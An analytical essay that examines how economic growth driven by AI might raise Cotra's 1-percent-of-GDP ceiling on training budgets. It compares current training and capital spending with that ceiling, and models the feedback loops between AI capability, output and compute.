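# Economic growth from AI and the ceiling on training budgets

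## The fixed ceiling on training budgets, and why growth might move it

Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) expect progress to speed up through an economic feedback loop, in which better AI raises economic output, higher output pays for more computing, and more computing makes better AI. This loop matters most for forecasts that cap the cost of the largest AI project at a fixed share of the economy, because the cap rises as the economy grows. The best known of these forecasts is the 2020 report usually called the biological anchors report, by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra assumed the economy would grow by 3 percent a year regardless of progress in AI. How much would her forecast, and others like it, change if AI made the economy grow faster?

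A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that starts out random. Developers run batches of examples through the network and adjust the numbers after each batch, until it gives good answers on new examples. The training run is all the computation that goes into producing the finished model, before anyone uses it. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), calls training a brute-force and expensive alternative to writing out instructions by hand. A single run could cost millions of dollars when he wrote.

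Researchers measure a training run by its "compute", the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is a single arithmetic step on two numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same for the whole world. The spending share is the fraction of output spent on training, or on AI compute more broadly, and it can rise even when output doesn't grow. The ceiling is the largest share of output that anyone could or would spend on one training run.

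### How Cotra dates an affordable run

Cotra tried to estimate when someone could first train a transformative AI, one with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* summarizes the two parts of her analysis as an estimate of how much compute the training run would need with 2020 methods, and a forecast of when that much compute would become obtainable, given hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress.

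Cotra based her estimate of the computation required mainly on the human brain. Her middle estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and she added a factor of ten because artificial networks may be less efficient. A network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable numbers and would need about 10¹³ examples to learn from. Multiplying the middle values for operations per second and number of examples gives roughly 10²⁹ operations if each example lasts one second from the model's point of view, and a billion times more if each lasts about thirty years. Cotra's estimates are centred ten times higher, at 10³⁰ for one-second examples, probably because she combined whole probability distributions and not just their middle values. Short, medium and long examples give three of her six "anchors". The others start from the information in the human genome, the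 computation a brain does over a lifetime (about 10²⁴ operations), and the computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution (about 10⁴¹). She put 65 percent of her weight on the first three anchors and 25 percent on the others, and kept 10 percent for the chance that all six are wrong.

That spread covers seventeen orders of magnitude, and most of it was far more than anyone could afford. Karnofsky estimated that, as of 2021, training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, much more than all the wealth in the world. But chips get cheaper, budgets grow, and better algorithms cut the number of operations needed. For each future year, Cotra calculated the probability that the richest willing buyer could afford the required computation. That probability passes one half in 2052.

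She shared the work in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that her quantitative estimates were "very much in flux". It came with a Python model so that readers could enter their own numbers.

### The spending rule

In Cotra's forecast, the budget for the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025, doubles every two years at first, and levels off at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, which grows by 3 percent a year.

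Cotra extrapolated the starting figure of $1 billion in 2025. The most expensive run she knew of from a published paper trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and cost about $1 million. She guessed that unpublished runs had already cost $2 million to $8 million, and she expected the steep growth of the 2010s to continue until the figure reached $1 billion. She based the doubling time on what companies could raise. The big technology firms each held around $100 billion in cash and could perhaps borrow several hundred billion more, so a run in the low hundreds of billions looked possible by 2040. Doubling every two years from $1 billion in 2025 gives $181 billion in 2040.

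Spending grows more slowly as it approaches the limit. Cotra joined the early growth to the ceiling with a logistic curve in logarithms. The logarithm of spending rises at a steady rate at first, then levels off as it nears the logarithm of the maximum. The doubling time of two years therefore applies only at the start. Other tabulations of her inputs give 2.5 years for the period after 2025.

A version with a sharp corner is easier to date. Ben Cottier's 2023 study *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* puts 1 percent of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. At 3 percent growth that becomes $262 billion in 2025. Spending meets the ceiling t years after 2025, when

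2^(t/2) = 262 × 1.03^t

and the solution is t ≈ 17.6, or the second half of 2042, at about $440 billion. (Cotra worked in 2020 dollars and Cottier's figure is for 2021, but correcting for that moves the answer by a month or two.)

| Year | Spending if it doubles every two years | Ceiling: 1% of US GDP | Spending as a share of US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $1 billion | $262 billion | 0.004% |
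| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $304 billion | 0.02% |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $352 billion | 0.09% |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $408 billion | 0.44% |
| 2042 | $362 billion | $433 billion | 0.84% |
| 2043 | $512 billion | $446 billion | above the ceiling |

If spending doubled every 2.5 years, it would reach the ceiling in 2047. On the smooth curve, spending approaches the ceiling more slowly and never quite reaches it. As a rough illustration, suppose the growth rate of spending is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling. This is cruder than Cotra's curve, but it starts at the same growth rate and approaches the same ceiling. Spending would then be about an eighth of the ceiling at the end of 2042 and would not reach half until the early 2060s.

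How spending approaches the ceiling therefore matters for any argument about growth. Under a sharp cap, a higher ceiling changes nothing until spending reaches the old one. If the cap is smooth, the distance to the ceiling affects the pace of spending from the start, so a higher ceiling means somewhat more spending every year. The ceiling matters to Cotra's forecast in both cases. Her median of 2052 falls about ten years after spending would reach a sharp cap, and during that time the budget can grow no faster than GDP.

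Cottier used the same threshold and estimated when the most expensive training run would pass it. Extending the growth rate of his full sample, a little more than a tripling every year, gave 2032. His best guess was 2040, with a 90 percent interval from 2033 to 2062, starting from $380 million in 2025 and growing more slowly, at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. He held the threshold at its 2021 value. If it rose by 3 percent a year, the 2040 date would be a little over a year later.

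Whether spending ever reaches the ceiling depends on how fast it grows, and forecasts of that growth have differed widely. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (the XPT), a 2022 contest on long-run risks, gave a median of $35 million for the most expensive run of 2024 and a doubling time of 8.4 years after that. At that rate, the largest run in 2100 would cost less than $20 billion, and spending would not reach the ceiling this century. Putting their views on hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model moves her median from about 2050 to about 2090, and spending accounts for more of the shift than either of the other two. But their spending forecast proved too low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million in 2022, more than the forecasters expected for the most expensive run of 2024.

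### Why 1 percent, and of what

Cotra based the 1 percent ceiling on two American megaprojects, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo program, which put people on the Moon. She inferred from them that a government can spend around 0.75 percent of GDP on one goal for about four years. Transformative AI ought to be worth more than either, economically and strategically, so she rounded up to 1 percent for five years, or 5 percent of one year's GDP in total. She assumed that the whole project, including researchers and many smaller experiments, would cost five times as much as the final training run, which leaves 1 percent of GDP for that run.

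The ceiling applies to the compute cost of a single training run as a share of one year's GDP. A country could therefore spend well over 1 percent of its GDP on AI without any single run coming near the limit.

The divisor of five is uncertain. Cotra thought that in 2020 whole projects cost 10 to 100 times as much as their final runs, and that the ratio would fall to between 2 and 10. A ratio of 2 would put the ceiling at 2.5 percent, and a ratio of 10 would put it at 0.5 percent. Under the sharp version of the rule, the date when spending reaches the ceiling varies only between 2040 and 2045, because spending that doubles every two years grows fivefold in less than five years. The level of the ceiling matters more after that date, because every later budget is a fixed multiple of it.

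Both precedents were state projects in a contest with a rival power, and governments may not treat AI the same way. For a private company to spend 1 percent of American GDP on one training run, wealth would have to be very concentrated. I would therefore treat 1 percent as a generous guess at what somebody might spend, but a poor forecast. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* still uses the comparison, defining such a project partly by compute investment reaching a share of US GDP similar to the peak of Manhattan or Apollo.

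Cotra based the ceiling on national GDP rather than gross world product (GWP). A reader of the draft pointed out that the spender might well be a multinational company whose fortunes follow the world economy. Cotra answered that she had considered GWP, but that it made her want a lower percentage, because coordination across the whole world would probably be weaker than within something the size of a nation. GDP also offered more reference points. The choice makes little difference to the date. World output is roughly four times that of the United States, and using 1 percent of it moves the crossing from 2042 to about 2047.

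In the same exchange, Cotra said she would have liked to see someone estimate the total gain from a transformative model, the share its developer would keep, and the size of the leading firm by then, and use these to calculate how much a rational firm would invest. She suspected that real firms would spend less because they can run short of capital.

### The compute identity

Behind the spending rule stands a piece of bookkeeping:

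training compute = output × spending share × operations per dollar

The right-hand side multiplies dollars, a fraction, and operations per dollar, which gives a number of operations, and the equation holds by definition. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* (2023) uses nearly the same breakdown, multiplying the fraction of GDP spent on the biggest run by the operations that this money buys. With Cotra's inputs for 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

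Algorithms need a further factor, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, effective compute doubles although nobody has bought a single extra chip.

In the early years of Cotra's projection, training spending grows by 41 percent a year. GDP growth accounts for 3 points of that, and a rising share of GDP spent on training accounts for nearly all the rest. Cotra also assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 32 percent more each year. Together, higher spending and cheaper compute multiply training compute by about 1.87 a year. Once the share reaches its ceiling, spending can grow only as fast as GDP, and the yearly multiple drops to about 1.36. From then on, only faster economic growth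 could make spending grow faster.

A rising ceiling would matter less if most of the growth in effective compute came from better algorithms, and so far algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra expected. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares her inputs, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model, with newer estimates from Epoch AI. Both forecasters came close on willingness to spend and the price of compute, but they put algorithmic progress at about 30 percent a year, while the newer estimate is about 200 percent. Effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they expected. A ceiling on spending doesn't limit algorithmic efficiency, so if better algorithms bring a sufficient training run within reach before spending gets near the ceiling, it makes little difference how fast the ceiling was rising.

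### An output term without AI in it

GDP growth in Cotra's model is a user input, set at 3 percent for every year from 2025 to 2100, and nothing else in the model can change it. The ceiling on training budgets therefore rises about ninefold over those 75 years, passing $1 trillion around 2070. Cotra also thinks it more likely than not that by 2070 somebody will be able to afford to train an AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, and it would be strange for growth to stay at 3 percent through such an event.

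The simplification is reasonable because Cotra was estimating when the first transformative training run would become affordable, and GDP growth after that run cannot affect the date. The fixed 3 percent growth rate is a mistake only if weaker AI makes the economy grow noticeably faster before that run.

Karnofsky raised this possibility in 2021, in a list of reasons Cotra's dates might be too late. He wrote that even AI unable to automate science might earn a lot of money or help researchers make compute cheaper and more efficient. That would lead to bigger models, which would bring in more money and improve compute further, making the decisive training run affordable earlier than Cotra's model projects.

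The part of this that runs through the wider economy rests on four premises:

1. Output caps spending. The most that anyone will pay for a training run is a more or less fixed share of what the economy produces.
2. AI raises output, and does so before it is transformative.
3. The extra output becomes training compute.
4. More training compute yields AI that raises output further.

The argument needs all of them, and each can fail in its own way.

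Raising the ceiling affects training budgets only if the ceiling limits spending, or at least slows it as spending gets close. While the largest training run costs a small fraction of the ceiling, developers can multiply their budgets by taking a larger share of the existing economy. Investors can also lend against expected future profits. Spending then rises before output does, so the size of today's economy is a poor guide to the ceiling.

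A developer's sales are weak evidence that AI raises output across the whole economy. A company that earns $50 billion from AI may have taken much of that revenue from other software firms, with little change in GDP. Karnofsky's "cash" could be revenue of this sort. It would let developers spend more by raising the spending share, without raising the ceiling. Output may also respond weakly to AI because of bottleneck tasks, which are necessary for production but which AI cannot do and other tasks replace poorly.

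Turning output into compute takes factory capacity as well as money. If the world doubles its spending on chips in a year when factories can make only a few more, the price of chips rises, operations per dollar fall, and total compute barely increases. Economists call the extra cost of expanding capital quickly an adjustment cost, and it rises with the speed of expansion.

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much output rises with compute. The usual measure is the elasticity of output with respect to compute, which is the percentage change in output when compute rises by one percent. If the elasticity is low, each trip around the loop adds less than the one before, and the economy ends up somewhat larger than it would have been. If it is high enough, each trip adds more than the last, and the result is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any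 increase in outside inputs such as the number of researchers. Some economists take seriously the possibility that this would lead to explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of about 30 percent a year or more.

Karnofsky's other route is a research feedback loop, in which AI helps researchers improve chips and algorithms. It speeds up AI research directly and enters the identity through operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, while the economic loop enters through output. Both loops can run at the same time, so a forecaster who sees AI progress accelerate can't conclude anything about the ceiling without knowing which loop is responsible. Research feedback could shorten Cotra's timeline by decades even if GDP never grew faster than 3 percent.

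## How close spending is to the ceiling, and how much growth would raise it

A higher ceiling makes no difference until spending gets near it, so the value of faster growth depends on how much room is left. That room varies by a factor of more than a thousand depending on which spending one counts. The largest training runs cost a tiny fraction of 1 percent of US output, while the capital spending of the biggest technology companies has already passed 1 percent.

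### What a run costs, and what the industry spends

The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* puts the US economy at $30 trillion, so Cotra's 1 percent rule would allow about $300 billion for a single training run. World output is roughly four times as large, so 1 percent of it is about $1.2 trillion.

Actual training runs cost far less than the ceiling. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training one of the most capable current models costs about $500 million in computing, and the next generation may need $1 billion to $10 billion. A $500 million run uses 0.0017 percent of annual US output. Its cost could grow 600-fold before reaching the ceiling, and the cost of a $10 billion run could grow 30-fold.

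Developers spend far more on research than on the final training runs of the models they release. Research spending also covers small-scale trial runs, synthetic data, and models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. These figures are rough. MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent without its video models, and the training compute of its main video model is largely a guess.

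OpenAI's proportions in 2024 suggest dividing Cotra's project budget by ten instead of five to get the ceiling for one run, which would lower that ceiling to about $150 billion. Including salaries would raise the divisor, since Denain and Wu count only compute, but one year's research serves several models, which would lower it.

OpenAI's total compute budget, which includes the cost of serving users, is larger still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, or 0.17 percent of US output. That is roughly triple its budget for 2025.

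Capital spending is the largest figure, and headlines usually quote it. Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026) added up the four companies' plans after their first-quarter results and found a total of $725 billion, 77 percent more than in 2025. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026), and Alphabet has raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026). Even before these increases, the total equaled 2.4 percent of US output, or 0.6 percent of world output. Some of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing and warehouses, and some goes abroad, so the 2.4 percent figure overstates the burden on the US economy.

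The industry spends more than 1 percent of output while its largest run costs a six-hundredth of that, mainly because capital spending buys machines that work for years, and most of them serve customers or run experiments. Suppose the four companies spent all $725 billion on chips, pooled them, and used them only for a single three-month run. If chips last two years, as Cottier assumed when he estimated the cost of past runs, the run would use up an eighth of their value, or about $91 billion. That is less than a third of Cotra's ceiling. A three-month run that reached $300 billion would need $2.4 trillion of hardware in one place or under one owner.

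### When spending would reach 1 percent

The dates depend on how fast spending grows, and several estimates have the cost of a final run roughly tripling each year. Cottier's full sample gives 3.1-fold annual growth. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the growth in training compute at fivefold a year, which means costs grow 3.8-fold if the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that spending on AI compute across the whole US industry rose more than 2.4-fold in both 2024 and 2025.

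The table assumes that all spending triples each year except capital spending, which grows by 77 percent a year. It also assumes that output grows by 3 percent a year from $30 trillion in 2026. Each date is the first year in which the spending would exceed the limit.

| Spending | Latest figure | Share of US output | Passes 1% of US output | Passes 1% of world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
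| One final run | $0.5 billion | 0.0017% | 2032 | 2034 |
| OpenAI's research compute (2024) | $5 billion | 0.017% | 2028 | 2030 |
| OpenAI's whole compute budget (2026) | $50 billion | 0.17% | 2028 | 2029 |
| Capital spending of four companies (2026) | $725 billion | 2.4% | by 2025 | 2027 |

The projected date for research compute spending to reach the ceiling is probably too early. If OpenAI's spending tripled every year from $5 billion in 2024, it would reach $45 billion in 2026 and $135 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure would leave only $5 billion of the $50 billion budget for serving users. The date for the cost of a final training run to reach the ceiling moves to 2034 if costs grow 2.4-fold a year, and to 2041 at Cottier's slower rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 1.6-fold) a year.

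Forecasts of capital spending also vary by source. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarizes a paper by Wachter and Wachter, who expect capital spending by five companies to rise from $755 billion in 2026 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. If it kept growing at that rate, 44 percent a year, it would pass 1 percent of world output in 2028.

None of these trends can continue for long after its crossing date, and capital spending would become unsustainable first. Growing at 77 percent a year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030. Wachter and Wachter's $1.09 trillion is about 19 percent of American private fixed investment, which puts all such investment, including housing and oil wells, at around $5.7 trillion. Four companies would then be spending more than the entire American private sector now invests. If the cost of a final training run tripled every year, it would reach about $40 billion by 2030,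 or 0.12 percent of US output.

So the industry's total spending will probably have to slow down while the largest run is still far below Cotra's ceiling. This is a problem for forecasts built on her rule, because a limit on all AI investment may bind first, and nobody knows where that limit is. Earlier booms give a rough idea. Vanguard, the investment company, compares AI with them by how much each raised its industry's investment as a share of GDP. Railroads and postwar car manufacturing peaked at about 1.3 percentage points above where they started, telecoms at about 1.2, and oil and gas at slightly more than telecoms. AI investment has already risen by about 1.1 points in less than four years. If AI follows the older booms, the economy's size could start to limit total spending within a year or two, and the economic loop would matter sooner than the cost of a single run suggests. But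 investors who expect AI to be worth more than railroads may go well past the old peaks, and current spending plans suggest that they will.

A company that spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs could in principle make one of them much larger without spending more, by giving up experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's supply of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold. Part of the recent growth in these runs therefore came from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to single runs, and that source of growth will run out too.

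### The argument that AI will run out of GDP

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia and one of Cunningham's co-authors, has announced a paper on this problem, *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*. Cunningham and colleagues listed it as forthcoming in September 2026. Their arguments against an acceleration include its point that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research.

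AI capabilities have followed straight lines on charts with a logarithmic scale, and those trends relied on spending that grew far faster than the economy. If the cost of a final run kept tripling every year while output grew by 3 percent, one run would cost the entire US GDP in about ten years. If output grew by 30 percent a year from today, it would take about thirteen, less than three years longer, because 30 percent growth is still so much slower than a tripling. The capability trends will therefore have to slow unless something other than spending sustains them.

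*From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether further scaling will be affordable, because that depends on the economic returns from AI itself. Progress requires less money if it comes mainly from new algorithms.

### What faster growth adds

Suppose the ceiling does limit spending, and output grows at a steady rate. The table compares two faster rates with Cotra's 3 percent. Its last two columns show how long developers would otherwise need to get the increase in compute that the extra output would pay for. These estimates ignore limits on construction and chip supply, treating every extra dollar as if it turned into working chips at once.

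| Growth of output | Ceiling after five years | Time for a tenfold rise | Gain over 3% growth after five years | Time saved if compute grows fivefold a year | Time saved if compute grows 36% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 1.2 times | 78 years | none | none | none |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 24 years | 1.39 times | 2.5 months | 1.1 years |
| 30% | 3.7 times | 9 years | 3.2 times | 9 months | 3.8 years |

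Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. At that pace, developers get a 3.2-fold increase in about nine months, mostly by spending more, and five years of explosive economic growth would add no more than that. In Cotra's model, training compute grows 36 percent a year after spending reaches the ceiling. Five years of explosive growth would then increase compute as much as almost nine years of ordinary growth.

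The larger savings also require algorithmic progress to slow along with compute growth. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If that continued after spending reached the ceiling, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year, and five years of explosive growth would save ten months instead of the 3.8 years in the table. Much of the disagreement over the economic loop is about whether algorithms can keep improving when compute stops growing quickly.

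Training costs would also reach the ceiling later if growth were faster, though not by much. If training costs tripled every year, output growth of 30 percent a year from 2026 would delay reaching the ceiling by about twenty months compared with 3 percent growth. Growth of 10 percent would delay it by five months.

All this assumes a sharp cap. Under the previous section's rough rule for a smooth cap, the growth rate of spending depends on how many orders of magnitude are left below the ceiling. At today's 600-fold gap, a ceiling 3.2 times higher would raise that rate by about 18 percent, so spending that would have tripled in a year would grow 3.7-fold instead. A ceiling 1.39 times higher would raise the rate by about 5 percent. These effects are small while the gap is this wide, but they grow as it closes.

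Growth of 30 percent is far outside modern experience, and a more moderate boom would raise the ceiling much less. In Wachter and Wachter's model of the economy, built to explain why companies are investing so heavily, average growth rises from 2 to 7 percent. Five years at 7 percent would leave the ceiling 21 percent higher than five years at 3 percent. Training compute now grows 21 percent in about six weeks. The gains so far have been smaller still. The Overshoot estimates that spending on data centers and related equipment made US GDP 0.2 to 0.3 percent larger in the second quarter of 2025 than if it had stayed on its earlier trend. That raises a ceiling of 1 percent of GDP by $600 million to $900 million, a little more than the price of one current training run.

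### What a slowdown in compute would cost

The savings in the last column of the table depend on how much AI progress slows when growth in compute slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to estimate this. It measures progress by the "time horizon" used by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

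Their model starts from two assumptions. The horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so efficiency then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that efficiency settles to this pace within months because compute is growing so fast.

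If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, both parts of effective compute grow in proportion to the total. Writing g for a growth rate and ε for the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute:

g(horizon) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g(research compute)

The horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been roughly constant. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. In this model, better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of compute, because finding them takes compute too.

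To check whether ε is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. On logarithmic scales, a common slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within groups. Correcting for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data raised that to 95 percent. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two families, and it flattens somewhat at the top.

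The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In these projections, compute stays close to its historical trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. Agents are then forecast to complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the tasks agents can complete that reliably today are shorter, so more of the remaining growth in task length falls in the period of slower compute growth.

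The result depends heavily on leaving human and AI researchers out of the equation for algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI researchers improve algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their model as valid only until such an acceleration starts. Adding human researchers changes little. If compute growth halves while hiring continues, growth of the horizon still falls by about 45 percent. AI researchers could change the result much more, since their numbers can grow far faster than any human staff.

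Other tests give longer delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for declining returns to compute, which the flattening at the top suggests are possible, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability grew from two years to seven.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The dates in the 2025 forecast are therefore probably too late. The faster pace also weakens the derivation, which depends on the horizon having grown at a constant rate. If the horizon's growth sped up and compute's growth did not, something other than compute contributed to the speedup.

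Still, the proportional rule gives a useful estimate of how economic growth could affect the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. If that continues, the spending share stops rising, and hardware gets cheaper at Cotra's rate, the horizon would double every 27 months with output growing by 3 percent a year, every 22 months at 10 percent, and every 15 months at 30 percent. Going from week-long to month-long tasks takes about two doublings, so 30 percent growth instead of 3 percent would cut that step from about four and a half years to two and a half.

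Even so, progress would be less than half as fast as in 2019–2025. If spending stayed a fixed share of output, output would have to grow by about 150 percent a year to maintain the earlier seven-month doubling. Faster growth can lessen a compute slowdown, but on these assumptions no plausible growth rate could substitute for spending a rising share of output.

### When AI companies grow and the economy does not

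Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, or about nine-tenths of its revenue of about $4.5 billion. Suppose another developer spent the same share, and took $300 billion a year in sales from software companies, advertising agencies and consultants while US output stayed at $30 trillion. If a tenth of its training budget went to its final run, that run would cost about $27 billion, more than fifty times the cost of a current run. The ceiling would still be $300 billion, because output had not grown.

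From inside the company, this looks just like the economic feedback loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of these loops, "output" can mean either GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the company-level loop is already under way, and think it could speed up AI progress without much effect on the wider economy.

The company's loop can be powerful, but it works by raising the spending share, which has a maximum. The imaginary developer would need revenue of about $3.3 trillion, or 11 percent of US output, for its final run to cost $300 billion. Once the developer can take no more revenue from other firms, its budget grows only as fast as the economy, which in this example does not grow.

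For the next several years, though, spending a rising share of GDP on training can increase budgets much more than economic growth can. The ceiling is 600 times what today's runs cost, and the economy would take 216 years to grow that much at 3 percent a year, 67 years at 10 percent, or 24 years at 30 percent. A forecast for the early 2030s may therefore lose little accuracy by leaving out AI's effect on GDP, provided it gets the spending share right.

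The share of output going to AI can rise before revenue does. Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, more than twice its sales, and investors covered the difference. Cunningham and colleagues say that most of what AI developers spend depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Such funding can also disappear quickly, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that companies may cut back sharply if their investments fail to earn revenue. If investors halved the share of output going to AI, then at 3 percent annual growth spending would take 23 years to return to its previous level. Even at 30 percent, it would take more than two and a half years.

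## When growth and AI progress sustain each other

Economic growth can pay for better AI, and better AI can raise output, without either speeding up. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from a research organization, explains why with round numbers. Suppose an economy has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output a year, and reinvests a tenth of that output. Its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1 percent. Once inputs have doubled to 400, growing by 1 percent takes 4 new units, which requires 40 units of output.

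If output has also doubled, growth stays at 1 percent. If output has quadrupled to 80, growth rises to 2 percent, and if it quadruples again with the next doubling of inputs, growth rises to 4 percent. But if output has risen only to 28, growth drops to 0.7 percent. In that case the economy still reinvests and grows, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Human population growth is one example of an accelerating loop. According to Forethought, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the first millennium, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people could farm more land and also found better ways to farm it, so doubling the population more than doubled the food supply.

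Cunningham and colleagues work out the same test for loops with several steps. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1 percent more compute makes AI 2 percent more capable, 1 percent more capability raises output by 0.1 percent, and 1 percent more output pays for 1 percent more new compute each year. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. Growth speeds up by itself if the strength is above 1 and holds steady if it is 1. If the strength is below 1, growth slows down unless something outside the loop keeps raising it.

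A loop below that threshold still amplifies outside pushes. With a strength of 0.2, a 1 percent push leads to another 0.2 percent, then 0.04 percent, and so on, for a total of 1.25 percent. In general, the loop multiplies the original push by 1/(1 − strength). This multiplier rises steeply near the threshold, from 2 at a strength of 0.5 to 10 at 0.9.

### Adding the loops together

AI progress and economic growth affect each other by several routes, and Cunningham and colleagues combine them into one condition. It uses these quantities:

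| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| A | Algorithmic efficiency |
| ΔA | Improvement in algorithmic efficiency over a short period |
| C | AI capability (not compute) |
| Y | Economic output |
| T | Training compute |
| D | Training data |
| E | Compute for experiments |
| K | Compute for running AI systems that do research |

Write ε(Y,C) for the elasticity of output with respect to capability, and the others in the same way. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, β is how quickly further improvements to algorithms become harder to find. The strengths are then:

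research loop = ε(ΔA,C) × ε(C,A) / β

training loops = ε(Y,C) × (ε(C,T) + ε(C,D))

research-compute loop = ε(Y,C) × (ε(ΔA,E) + ε(ΔA,K)) × ε(C,A) / β

and progress accelerates by itself when

research loop + training loops + research-compute loop > 1

The research loop bypasses the wider economy: AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable. A high β weakens it.

The training loops are the simplest form of the economic feedback loop. Extra output pays for training compute or produces more data, and the loops need no new algorithms.

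The research-compute loop combines the two. AI raises output, the extra output pays for experiments and for more AI researchers, and their discoveries improve the next models. This loop depends on both β and the economy's response.

Both economic routes contain the factor ε(Y,C), so they vanish if more capable AI doesn't raise output, and only the research loop remains. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen for a while. AI might become very good at work that is easy to check, such as optimizing code, and improve much more slowly at the messier work that fills most of the economy. Algorithms would then improve ever faster with little effect on economic growth.

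The condition also assumes that if output is 1 percent higher, the economy adds 1 percent more training compute, data and research compute each year. This is reasonable if the economy spends a fixed share of output on them at fixed prices. But if adjustment costs mean that a 1 percent increase in spending buys only half a percent more new compute, both economic routes are half as strong. A rising spending share would make them stronger for a while.

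An invented example shows how the loops can work together. Capability is measured by effective compute, so ε(C,A) and ε(C,T) are both 1, and data is ignored. In the example, β is 0.5. Increasing capability by 1 percent speeds up algorithmic discovery by 0.3 percent and raises output by 0.3 percent. Increasing research compute by 1 percent speeds up discovery by 0.25 percent.

| What AI improves | Research loop | Training loop | Research-compute loop | Sum |
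| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research only | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Output only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

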